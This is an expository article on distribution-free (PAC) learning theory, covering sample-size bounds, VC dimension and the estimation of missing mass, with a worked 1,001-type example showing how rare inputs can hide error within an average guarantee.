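# Rare inputs and the shape of the input distribution in distribution-free learning theory

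## What a learning guarantee says

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of programs that learn rules from examples, including how many examples and how much computing time they need. The field's standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which grew out of Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The best-known results about PAC learning are distribution-free, meaning they hold for any probability distribution over inputs, provided the distribution is the same in training and in use.

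A distribution-free guarantee holds even if nearly every input is rare. But it bounds average error, and a single rare input has almost no effect on that average.

### Inputs, labels and error

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the example of a bank that wants to predict which customers will default on a loan. An input x is a customer, described by a credit history, and its label is yes or no. A fixed but unknown function f, called the target, assigns the correct label to every input. The bank has a training sample of m past customers whose labels it knows. The customers in the sample and all future customers are drawn independently from an input distribution D, which assigns a probability to each possible input. The bank does not know D.

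A learner is an algorithm that takes the sample and returns a prediction rule h. It picks h from a hypothesis class H, the set of rules under consideration, which might contain every rule of the form "predict default if income is below a". The error of h is the probability that it gives a fresh input the wrong label:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x is a new draw from D.

Each input therefore counts in proportion to its probability. A rule that is wrong about only one kind of customer has an error of 0.5 if that kind makes up half of the bank's customers, while a rule that is wrong about ten thousand kinds has an error of only 0.001 if together they make up a thousandth of the customers.

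### The PAC definition

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out the modern definition. Leaving aside its limits on running time, and using one class both for the possible targets and for the learner's rules, it comes to this. An algorithm PAC learns H if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that

for every distribution D, every target f in H, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m(ε, δ) examples, the algorithm returns a rule with error at most ε.

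The guarantee fixes the sample size before the distribution, so the bank can work out how many customers it needs without knowing anything about who its customers are. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, make this an explicit condition: the bound on the sample size must not depend on the distribution. If the order were reversed, the bank would have to know D to know when to stop collecting data.

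The guarantee must hold for every target in H, which rules out an algorithm that succeeds only because it already contains a description of one target. Pitt and Valiant observe in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that any single concept is trivially learnable this way.

The error parameter ε and the confidence parameter δ are easy to confuse because both are probabilities of something going wrong, but ε is about future inputs and δ is about the training sample. Kearns, Li and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* with a learner that tries to tell lions from other animals. Suppose that a few very small lions exist but none is in the sample. The learner will keep "is large" as a condition for being a lion and will misclassify the small ones. This adds little to its error because small lions are rare under D, and ε limits that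 error. Now suppose that by bad luck every lion in the sample can walk on two legs, as circus lions can. The learner will make that a condition too, and its rule will fail on most lions. No algorithm can rule out such a sample, but δ limits how often one leads to a bad rule.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training samples lead to a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs. The definition does not restrict where the errors fall, so they may be spread thinly over all kinds of input or include every member of one rare group.

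### Why ε cannot be zero

Servedio points out that a learner that had to be exactly right might need to see every possible input to rule out very rare "corner cases". Pitt and Valiant had already argued in 1988 that a concept may have "very bizarre examples" of low probability, and that it is unreasonable to expect a program to classify all of them correctly.

For any sample size m, some distributions include an input with probability 1/(1000m), and m draws from such a distribution have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it. If the sample misses that input, the learner can only guess its label, unless the rules in H tie it to the labels of inputs in the sample. Collecting more data does not remove the problem, since for any larger m there are distributions with a still rarer input. This is why Aaronson remarks that no finite sample is enough if one insists on ε = 0. No finite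 sample is enough for δ = 0 either, because a random sample always has some chance of being useless.

Valiant's own model was stricter about one kind of error. Textbooks usually credit the 1984 paper with the PAC definition, but Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that the model in it is a different one. Valiant's learner received only positive examples. It could also ask whether any input of its choosing was positive, and the rule it returned could never give a false yes. (Valiant did sketch the two-sided version as an alternative.)

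One of the classes that Hanneke and colleagues analyse is PAC learnable only because the learner is allowed to be wrong about a rare input. The inputs form an infinite set, and the class H contains the rule "always yes" and, for each input, the rule "yes to everything except this one". A PAC learner can easily learn H by predicting yes everywhere unless a no turns up in the sample. If the exception has a probability above ε, a large enough sample will very probably contain it. If its probability is ε or less, missing it adds at most ε to the error. Under Valiant's original conditions the same class is not learnable, because no finite number of questions can rule out an exception somewhere in an infinite set.

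### Why the distribution is left open

In Valiant's paper, examples follow a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature", and the definition of learnability covers every such distribution. The most direct reason, given by Kearns and colleagues (including Valiant), is that statistical pattern recognition could already find approximate rules under particular assumed distributions, but those distributions did not necessarily represent nature. Real inputs have awkward dependencies. For example, few lions walk on two legs but almost all circus lions may do so, and a convenient formula for the distribution would probably miss this. Servedio adds that people often know little about the setting in which a learner will work.

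A useful theorem is possible on these terms because D both supplies the training sample and sets the weights by which the error is measured. Ernest Davis, reviewing a later book by Valiant in SIAM News (2013), explains this with mammals. A learner whose sample contains no platypuses or echidnas may conclude that mammals bear live young. That rule is wrong for the egg-layers but approximately correct, since egg-layers are rare. If 99.9% of the mammals in the distribution were platypuses and echidnas, the learner would probably conclude that mammals lay eggs, and that rule would be approximately correct under that distribution. Whether an input such as a platypus is rare therefore depends on the distribution.

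Valiant's paper gives a more quantitative illustration, using an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S different types in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw a sample whose types account for at least 99% of the marbles. Valiant shows that 200(S + ln 100) draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99%, whatever the proportions. For ten types, that is fewer than 3,000 draws. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new type, and there are only S types to find. Rarer types are harder to find, but missing them matters less because they make up less of the urn. These effects offset each other, so the bound doesn't depend on the proportions. However, a successful sample can still miss most of the types if most of them are very rare, because the guarantee is about the share of marbles represented, not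 the share of types.

Valiant concluded from this way of counting that teacher and learner need to agree only on an overwhelming fraction of natural inputs, and that what a program does with unnatural ones "has no relevance". That is easy to accept for inputs that never occur, but an input that occurs once in a million draws is natural, and teacher and learner may still disagree on it. The PAC definition gives it a weight of one in a million. Whether that weight is right depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the definition does not take into account.

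The distribution D can be arbitrary, but it must not change over time. Kearns and colleagues make no other assumption about D. Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of the basic theory is that it requires the same distribution in training and in use.

### Why the labelling rules must be limited

Distribution-free theory assumes nothing about which inputs are common, but it does assume something about how labels relate to inputs, through the choice of the class H. A class that is too rich cannot be learned. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, Soviet mathematicians who began developing the theory in the 1960s.

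A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) works through thresholds on a line, where each rule answers yes at or above some number a and no below it. A single point can get either label, depending on where a lies. With two points, no threshold can give yes to the left one and no to the right one, so d = 1 even though there are infinitely many thresholds. Intervals, with yes inside and no outside, can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points yes, no, yes, so d = 2. Allowing unions of up to s intervals raises d to 2s, and with no limit on s it is infinite. The VC dimension depends only on the class, not on how probable any input is.

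The no-free-lunch theorem shows that learning can fail when the class is too rich for the sample. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves a version in which the sample size m is at most half the VC dimension. Then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution, with a target in H, on which the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a rule with error above 1/8.

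The proof starts with 2m equally likely inputs that H shatters, each labelled by a fair coin toss. The sample contains at most m of them, so at least half of the probability lies on inputs that the learner has not seen. The sample carries no information about their labels, so any prediction there is wrong with probability ½. The error averaged over all labellings is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼, so at least one labelling gives an average error of ¼ or more. A standard inequality turns that average into the stated probabilities.

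The input distribution in this proof is uniform. Knowing it exactly would not help a learner, because the labels it has seen have no connection to the ones it has not. The proof does not show that learning is hopeless in general, since the bad case depends on both m and the algorithm, and Sutherland notes that labels in the real world are not assigned uniformly at random. But some restriction on the rules is unavoidable. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class of rules is learnable in the distribution-free sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

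The definition above also assumes that some rule in H makes no errors (the realizable case). A bank has little reason to believe that of any rule based on income. Agnostic learning drops the assumption and requires the learner's error to be at most ε above that of the best rule in H. If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.01 allows the learner to be wrong 21% of the time. "Best" again means best on average, so the best rule may be wrong about every member of a small group. The same classes are learnable in both senses, although agnostic learning generally needs more data. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) counts this equivalence among the field's best-known and most surprising results.

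### The 1,001-type example

As a small artificial example, suppose that inputs come in 1,001 types. One common type has probability 0.9, and each of the other 1,000 has probability 0.0001, so the rare types have a total probability of 0.1. Every type has an arbitrary yes/no label, so knowing one label doesn't help predict another. The hypothesis class contains every possible labelling, so it shatters the whole set of types, its VC dimension is 1,001, and the case is realizable.

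The learner gets 10,000 independent draws with their labels. It stores the label of each type it has seen and flips a coin for each type it has not. Since 10,000 is far more than half of 1,001, the no-free-lunch theorem in the form above does not apply. On average, about 9,000 of the draws go to the common type and about 1,000 to the rare ones, or one per rare type. But some rare types will turn up two or three times and others not at all.

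## Deriving a bound that holds for every input distribution

The PAC definition requires one sample size that works for every input distribution. For a finite hypothesis class, Blumer and colleagues derive such a sample size in a few lines.

### The proof for finite classes

Suppose that H contains finitely many rules, including the target f, and that the learner returns a consistent rule, meaning a rule in H that agrees with every label in the sample. At least one consistent rule always exists, because f is one. But a bad rule, one with error above ε, may also agree with the whole sample, and the learner could then return it.

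1. Take one bad rule h. The inputs that it gets wrong form its error region. The probability of that region under D is the error of h, so it is above ε.
2. Every training draw also comes from D, so it lands in the error region with probability above ε. If it does, its label contradicts h and the learner cannot return h. The chance that a single draw fails to contradict h is therefore below 1 − ε.
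3. The draws are independent, so the chance that h agrees with all m of them is below (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−εm), because 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε).
4. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that any bad rule agrees with the whole sample is below |H|e^(−εm).
5. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives

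m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With this many examples, the probability that every consistent rule has error at most ε is at least 1 − δ. The learner can therefore return any consistent rule.

D drops out between steps 1 and 2 because the probability of the error region is both the rule's error rate in use and the chance that a training draw reveals a mistake. A rule that is wrong about 2% of the bank's customers has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of being right about all 500 customers in a random sample. A rule that is wrong about 0.01% of them has a 95% chance, but returning it lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The proof never uses the probability of any individual input, so the bound holds whether the error region is one common kind of customer or a million rare ones.

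The union bound is necessary because the learner picks its rule after seeing the sample. For a single rule fixed in advance, ln(1/δ)/ε examples would be enough, which is 60 for ε = δ = 0.05. A learner that searches billions of rules has billions of chances to find a bad one that fits by luck. But each bad rule's chance of fitting shrinks exponentially with m, so the number of additional examples needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules. As Servedio points out, the number of examples is therefore proportional to the length of the description needed to specify a rule. Finding a consistent rule may still take an impractical amount of computing time.

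### Two worked cases

A conjunction is a rule that answers yes when every condition on a list holds, such as "has a job and has never missed a payment". If 20 yes/no attributes describe each customer, a conjunction can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. That makes 3^20 conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. With ε = δ = 0.05,

m = 20 × (21.97 + 3.00) ≈ 500.

As a check, any one bad rule has a chance of at most e^(−25), or about 1.4 in 100 billion, of agreeing with all 500 examples. Multiplying by 3.5 billion rules gives 0.048, just under δ. There are about a million possible inputs, so the sample contains at most 1 in 2,000 of them.

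The learner that Servedio describes for this class starts with all 40 possible conditions and deletes each one that a positive example violates. It never deletes a condition that belongs to the target, so it never labels a negative input as positive. It makes mistakes only on positive inputs that violate a leftover condition, which no positive example in the sample violated. The small lions of the previous section were inputs of this kind.

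The same learner can handle a richer class if it treats every "either A or B" as a new attribute, which raises the number of attributes from 20 to at most 1,600. The new attributes overlap heavily, so their joint distribution is very different from the original one. A distribution-free guarantee still applies, whereas one that assumed independent attributes would not.

In the 1,001-type example, H contains all 2^1001 labellings, and ln(2^1001) is about 693.8. With the same ε and δ,

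m = 20 × (693.8 + 3.0) ≈ 13,940.

The learner in that example has only 10,000 draws. Solving the same formula for ε shows that, with 95% confidence, its error is at most about 7%. This bound holds for every distribution over the 1,001 types.

### Valiant's urn

Valiant derives a bound for the same problem differently, using an urn of marbles. His general result is that 2h(S + ln h) draws from an urn with S types of marble are enough, with probability above 1 − 1/h, to see types that make up all but a 1/h share of the marbles. The parameter h stands for both 1/ε and 1/δ.

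To prove this, call a draw a success if it produces a new type. Suppose that after m draws the unseen types make up at least 1/h of the urn. The set of unseen types can only shrink, so it also made up at least 1/h before every earlier draw. Each draw therefore had at least a 1/h chance of success, even as the set of unseen types changed. Yet there were fewer than S successes, since at least one type is still missing. In 2h(S + ln h) trials with a success chance of 1/h, the expected number of successes is 2(S + ln h), which is more than twice S. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, shows that the chance of fewer than S successes is below 1/h.

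For S = 1,001 and h = 20, the formula gives 40 × (1,001 + 3.0), or about 40,160 draws. This is nearly three times the 13,940 from the finite-class bound, although both bound the same quantity. In the 1,001-type example, one of the consistent rules is wrong about every unseen type. So all consistent rules have error at most 5% exactly when the unseen types have a total probability of at most 5%.

Valiant's figure is larger partly because it is derived as if each of the 1,001 discoveries had only a 1-in-20 chance per draw. The early ones actually come much faster, and the first draw always produces a new type. At a 1-in-20 chance, the expected wait is already 20 × 1,001 = 20,020 draws. The factor of 2 then adds a margin that keeps the formula simple for all values of S and h. An exact binomial calculation would give about 21,000 draws.

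The finite-class proof takes each possible set of types with total probability above 5% and bounds the chance that the sample contains no type from that set, instead of following the discoveries one by one. There are at most 2^1001 such sets, so each type contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the bracket in the formula, compared with 2 in Valiant's formula.

### Infinite classes

A class of income thresholds contains infinitely many rules, so the finite-class formula gives no bound for it. For some infinite classes, a bound can be proved separately. Blumer and colleagues give the example of "medium build", which they define for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". This is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

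We mark off a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample has an example in each of the four strips, the learner's rectangle reaches into all of them, and the part it leaves out has probability at most ε. The chance that m draws all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 350 examples.

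The strips exist only in the proof, and the learner doesn't need to know where they are. Their width depends on D. If few men of medium build are close to six feet tall, the top strip has to cover several inches to reach probability ε/4, and the learner may be wrong about every man in it.

The general argument goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who counted the different ways the rules can label a finite set of inputs rather than the rules themselves. The growth function Γ(m) is the largest number of labellings that H can produce on m inputs. It is m + 1 for thresholds and 1 + m(m + 1)/2 for intervals. On ten inputs, thresholds therefore produce at most 11 labellings and intervals at most 56, out of 1,024 possible labellings.

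As long as m is no larger than the VC dimension d, the growth function equals 2^m, by the definition of d. Sauer's lemma limits it from there on:

Γ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Thresholds and intervals reach the first of these limits exactly. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, the second limit is about 10^24, while the number of conceivable labellings is about 10^301.

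Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, prove the lemma by induction. They set aside one of the m inputs, x. Each labelling of the other m − 1 inputs extends to x in one or two ways, so the total is the number of labellings of the m − 1 inputs plus the number that extend both ways. The labellings that extend both ways have VC dimension at most d − 1, because if they shatter some set, H shatters that set together with x. So the limit for m inputs and dimension d is the sum of the limits for (m − 1, d) and (m − 1, d − 1). This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and applying it repeatedly gives the sum above.

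The remaining difficulty is that a rule's error depends on all inputs, not just a finite set. The proof handles this with a technique called symmetrisation, which introduces a hypothetical second sample of m independent examples from D and uses it to measure error on finitely many inputs.

1. Suppose that some bad rule agrees with the whole training sample. Its error is above ε, so on the second sample it will make more than εm mistakes on average. If m is at least 8/ε, it will make at least εm/2 mistakes more than half the time. The chance that a bad rule agrees with the training sample is therefore at most twice the chance of a second event: some rule makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second.
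2. All the draws are independent and come from the same D. Drawing 2m examples together and splitting them at random into two halves is therefore equivalent to drawing the two samples separately.
3. Hold the 2m examples fixed. The rules in H can label them in at most Γ(2m) ways. Take one labelling with M mistakes, where M is at least εm/2. The chance that a random split puts all M mistakes in the second half is at most 2^(−M), as if each mistake depended on a coin toss.
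4. By the union bound over labellings, the chance that a bad rule agrees with the training sample is at most 2Γ(2m)2^(−εm/2).

By Sauer's lemma, Γ(2m) grows no faster than a power of m, while 2^(−εm/2) shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually falls below δ. Blum and Sharma show that

m = (8/ε)(d ln(16/ε) + ln(2/δ))

examples are enough.

The bound in step 3 doesn't depend on D. D determined which 2m inputs were drawn, but the probability in that step comes only from the random split, and the bound is the same for any 2m inputs. An input that appears once among the 2m examples is equally likely to be in either half. Inputs too rare to appear in either half aren't counted, and the learner's mistakes on them must have total probability at most ε.

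The general VC formula can be looser or tighter than a bound from counting the rules directly, depending on the class. For the 1,001-type example, where d = 1,001, the VC formula gives about 924,000 examples, while counting the rules gives 13,940. Blumer and colleagues give the example of linear separators, rules that add up weighted attributes and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. On n yes/no attributes there are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) of them, so ln|H| grows with n², but their VC dimension is at most n + 1. With 1,000 attributes, counting the rules gives at least 6.9 million examples, while the VC formula again gives about 924,000.

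### The best known rates

The VC formula grows like (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε as ε shrinks. A better proof cannot remove the factor ln(1/ε) for consistent learners in general. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, explain that for some classes every proper learner needs it, meaning every learner that always returns a rule from H. In 2016 Steve Hanneke, building on work by Hans Simon, found an improper learner that needs only on the order of

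(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. This matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor. The learner trains many consistent rules on carefully chosen parts of the sample and takes a majority vote.

A much simpler method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains one consistent rule on each, and takes a majority vote. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that this achieves the best possible rate for the error averaged over training samples, which a single consistent rule cannot guarantee. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves the earlier paper's conjecture that the method is also optimal in the PAC sense, with probability 1 − δ. The vote is wrong about an input only if at least two of the three rules are. Because the rules come from independent blocks, their error regions overlap little, and the bound on the probability of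 the overlap has no logarithmic factor.

"Optimal" here describes only how the required number of examples grows. The error bound that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove for n examples is 10^7(d + ln(1/δ))/n. With d = 1,001 and ε = δ = 0.05, this bound requires about 200 billion examples, compared with 924,000 from the older formula. The true constant is probably far smaller, but the proven one is too large to be useful for planning a sample. The vote is also not the best method for every problem. In the 1,001-type example, a learner that stores every label is always right about a type that it has seen once. With the vote, only one of the three rules has seen that type, and if the other two each guess its label with a coin flip, the majority is wrong a quarter of the time.

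In the agnostic case, a single mistake is not enough to eliminate a rule. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), returns the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Telling a rule with 20% error from one with 21% requires comparing how often each errs on the sample, and the random variation in a frequency shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples. For a finite class, the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency strays from its probability, show that (2/ε²)(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough. For the conjunctions over 20 attributes this is about 20,500 examples, compared with 500 in the realizable case. For a class of VC dimension d, ERM needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, and no learner can improve on that rate for all distributions.

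Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, note that a rate that holds for all distributions may be too pessimistic for the single distribution a learner faces. They show that, for a finite class, the excess error can fall exponentially with n under each fixed distribution. But the rate of this decay depends on the distribution, and a rare input can make it very slow, so a bank that knows nothing about D cannot use this result to calculate the sample size it needs.

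Many problems fall between the realizable case and the fully agnostic one, because the best rule in H makes some errors but only a few. If L* is the error of the best rule, the lowest excess error that a learner can guarantee with n examples is on the order of

√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

When L* = 0, only the faster realizable rate remains. If we ignore the constants and the δ terms, then for d = 10, L* = 0.01 and n = 100,000 the expression is about 0.001, whereas the general agnostic rate √(d/n) is 0.01.

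Hanneke and colleagues proved that ERM, like every proper learner, falls short of this rate by a factor of √ln(1/L*) over a wide range of L*. They also built the first learner that beats ERM in the agnostic case. It looks for pairs of nearly optimal rules that often disagree with each other. Wherever two rules disagree, one of them is wrong, and since both have low error, the disagreements fill only a small region, with probability on the order of L*. Outside this region, the best achievable error is lower than before. Inside it, the learner has only about L*n examples, so the rule it trains there may have an excess error of √(d/(L*n)). As in the finite-class proof, the region's low probability makes up for the shortage of examples, since multiplying by it reduces the excess error to √(L*d/n), the target rate.

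Their bound still had extra logarithmic factors in its second term. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removes them with a learner that reaches the optimal rate for every L* without taking L* as an input. The constant in its bound is even larger, in the hundreds of millions.

Rare inputs cause all the difficulty in another intermediate case, where each input always has the same label but no rule in H gets all the labels right. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study classes in which any two rules disagree on at most K inputs. They show that, for fixed d and δ, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was about K/ε, so for K = 1,000 the factor multiplying 1/ε falls from 1,000 to 10.

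Their learner combines ERM with memorisation. It cannot be wrong about an input it has memorised, so the difficulty in a hard case has to come from unseen inputs. Their hard case spreads a small total probability evenly over many inputs and sets the labels by slightly biased coin tosses. Either "always yes" or "always no" is then slightly more accurate on these inputs, but the learner cannot determine which from too small a sample.

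### Common misreadings

H must contain every rule that the learner could have returned on any sample, so the analyst must fix H before looking at the data. Suppose an analyst looks at 60 labelled customers, writes down a rule that repeats their labels and predicts "no default" for everyone else, and then declares that H contains only this rule. The rule could be wrong about most other customers, but because ln|H| = 0, the 60 examples would seem to guarantee an error of at most 5%.

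A less obvious version of the mistake is to keep adding intervals to a union until it matches the sample, stop at three, and use the bound for d = 6. On another sample the learner might have gone on to thirty, so its real class is unions of any number of intervals, which has infinite VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues show that such a learner can still succeed if the sample size can grow with the number of intervals in the target. Choosing between finite classes after seeing the data is also harmless if the analyst listed them all beforehand and counts the rules in all of them. With ten classes of equal size, this adds at most ln(10)/ε examples, or 46 for ε = 0.05.

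Another mistake is to count examples as independent when they are not. Suppose the bank's 500 monthly records come from only 50 customers, whose records hardly change from month to month. A rule with 5% error then has about an 8% chance of agreeing with all 500 records. With 500 independent customers, the chance would be less than one in a hundred billion. Rare inputs are especially prone to this problem because they often arrive in clusters. If every default of some unusual kind dates from the same recession, a sample will contain either many of them or none. The symmetrisation argument also fails if the bank trains the rule on last year's customers and applies it to next year's, unless the two groups are as alike as two halves of a random split.

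Finally, the bound limits the average error under D, not the error on each input. With ε = 0.05, the inputs that the predictor gets wrong have a total probability of at most 5% under D, but this does not give a particular customer a 95% chance of a correct prediction. If the customer's type has probability p, the sample contains that type with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is close to zero when p is far below 1/m. In the 1,001-type example, a predictor with an error of 5% can be wrong on 500 of the 1,000 rare types.

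## Working out how much error rare inputs can hide

Suppose that a rule's overall error is at most ε, and take any region R of the input space with probability p under D. Mistakes inside R are part of the overall error, so

p × (error within R) ≤ ε,

and the error within R is at most ε/p. Once p is ε or less, this ceiling reaches 100%, and the rule can be wrong about every input in R without breaking the guarantee.

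| Probability of the region (p) | Highest possible error in the region when overall error is at most 1% | Overall error needed to hold the region to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.005% |

A rule reaches the ceiling if all its mistakes fall in R. The last column gives the overall error that would guarantee a chosen error rate within R. In the finite-class formula the sample size is proportional to 1/ε, so using the overall error to keep errors below 5% within a region of probability 0.1% takes a thousand times as much data as keeping the overall error itself below 5%.

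The ceiling does not show how much error a particular learner will make in the region. If the learner stores labels, its error there depends on which inputs its sample missed.

### Missing mass in the 1,001-type example

The missing mass is the total probability of the inputs that do not appear in the training sample. An input with probability p is absent from m independent draws with probability (1 − p)^m, so

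expected missing mass = the sum of p(1 − p)^m over all inputs.

In the 1,001-type example, the common type is practically certain to appear. Each rare type has a chance of 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.368, of being absent. On average the sample therefore misses about 368 of the 1,000 rare types, and the missed types have a total probability of about 3.7%. The number of missed types varies little from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 15.

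The learner flips a coin for each unseen type, so its expected overall error is half the missing mass, or 1.84%. All of this error falls on the rare types, which make up a tenth of the inputs, so the expected error on them is 18.4%. The 7% bound on overall error from the previous section would allow an error as high as 70% on them.

If the same 1,001 types are instead equally likely, the chance that 10,000 draws miss a given type falls to about 1 in 22,000, and about 95% of samples contain every type. The expected missing mass is 0.0046% and the expected error is 0.0023%, about 800 times lower than before. The labels, hypothesis class and sample size are unchanged. The 7% bound is also unchanged, because it has to hold for both distributions.

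### The worst shape

A type with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^m to the expected missing mass after m draws. With 10,000 draws, a type of probability 0.0001 contributes 0.0037 percentage points. A type ten times as common contributes almost nothing, because it almost always appears in the sample. A type ten times as rare is usually absent, but its probability is so small that it contributes only 0.0009 percentage points.

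A type with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^m to the expected missing mass after m draws. The derivative of p(1 − p)^m is (1 − p)^(m−1) × (1 − (m + 1)p), so the contribution peaks at p = 1/(m + 1), where it is just under 1/(em). With S types, the expected missing mass is therefore at most S/(em), as *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) points out. For 1,001 types and 10,000 draws, this bound is 3.68%.

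When m is much larger than S, the types cannot all have a probability near 1/m, because their probabilities would not add up to one. Giving the remaining probability to a single common type loses only that type's contribution. Berend and Kontorovich prove that once m passes roughly S + √(2S), or 1,046 for 1,001 types, the worst distribution has one heavy type and all the others equally light, each with a probability just above 1/(m + 1). Below that threshold, the uniform distribution is the worst. The 1,001-type example is therefore almost exactly the worst case for a learner with 10,000 draws.

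This distribution is not the worst case for other sample sizes. With 100,000 draws, its expected missing mass drops to 0.0005%, while a distribution with rare types of probability 1/100,000 would still leave 0.37% unseen. The ceiling over all distributions falls in proportion to 1/m, but the missing mass under any fixed distribution with finitely many types eventually falls exponentially.

The ceiling also requires a limit on the number of types. If 10,000 rare types share the same total probability of 0.1, then 10,000 draws miss about 9% of the distribution instead of 3.7%. With infinitely many types, there is no ceiling. Berend and Kontorovich show that for any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution has an expected missing mass that stays above it. The missing mass still tends to zero under each distribution, but no single sample size is large enough for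 all of them. They recover a bound proportional to 1/m, even with infinitely many types, by limiting how many types can have probabilities within a factor of two of one another.

### Estimating the missing mass from a sample

These calculations use probabilities that the bank does not know. The Good–Turing estimate uses only the sample. It is the share of draws that are singletons, meaning draws whose type appears exactly once in the sample.

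This works because a draw is a singleton exactly when its type does not appear among the other m − 1 draws, so it would have been new if drawn after them. The share of draws that are singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next draw will be of a new type.

In *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, McAllester and Schapire repeat I. J. Good's account of the method's wartime origin. Users of the German navy's Enigma machine picked a three-letter sequence from a book as part of the key. They tended to reuse entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing wanted to estimate the chance that the current entry had been used before. Good worked with him and published the analysis in 1953.

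In the 1,001-type example, the sample contains about 368 singletons on average, so the estimate averages 3.68%, the same as the missing mass. Its typical error is about 0.27 percentage points. In general, the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/m. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/m, and that no estimator can stay below 0.25/m for all distributions. For 10,000 draws, these correspond to typical errors of 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points.

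McAllester and Schapire turn the estimate into a confidence limit that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ share of singletons + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/m).

For 10,000 draws and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.2 percentage points. The two-sided version has a margin of 79 points, which is almost useless at this sample size, but both margins shrink to zero as the sample size m grows.

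Later work tightened the upper limit. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) cites a result by McAllester and Ortiz that the missing mass exceeds its average by more than √(ln(1/δ)/m) with probability at most δ. Combining this with McAllester and Schapire's limit on how far the singleton share strays from its average cuts the margin to about 4.6 percentage points. In the 1,001-type example, the bank could then be 95% confident that the missing mass is below about 8.3%. The finite-class bound gives 7%, but it requires knowing that there are only 1,001 types.

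The margin in Mourtada's own bound shrinks like ln(1/δ)/m, while the older bound's margin shrinks like the square root of that. Under the older bound, keeping the missing mass near 0.1% with high confidence takes on the order of a million times ln(1/δ) draws. Mourtada's bound lowers this to about a thousand times ln(1/δ), or the number needed to bring the average down to 0.1% if that is larger. The new bound is the best possible for most distributions, up to constants. But the proven constants are in the thousands, and at 10,000 draws the bound on the missing mass is above 100%.

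The missing mass is an upper bound on the error of any learner that is right about every input it has seen. This bound is informative only if inputs recur. If every customer's credit history is unique, all the draws are singletons and the estimated missing mass is 100%. A learner may still do well if the rules in H relate the labels of different inputs, as conjunctions do.

### When no estimate is accurate in relative terms

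An error of 0.3 percentage points matters little when the missing mass is 3.7%, but it is 30 times as large as a missing mass of 0.01%. When the 1,001 types are equally likely, 10,000 draws usually contain no singletons, so the estimate is zero. But about 5% of samples lack at least one type, which makes the true missing mass at least 0.1%.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can bring the ratio of its estimate to the true missing mass close to one for every distribution, given enough data.

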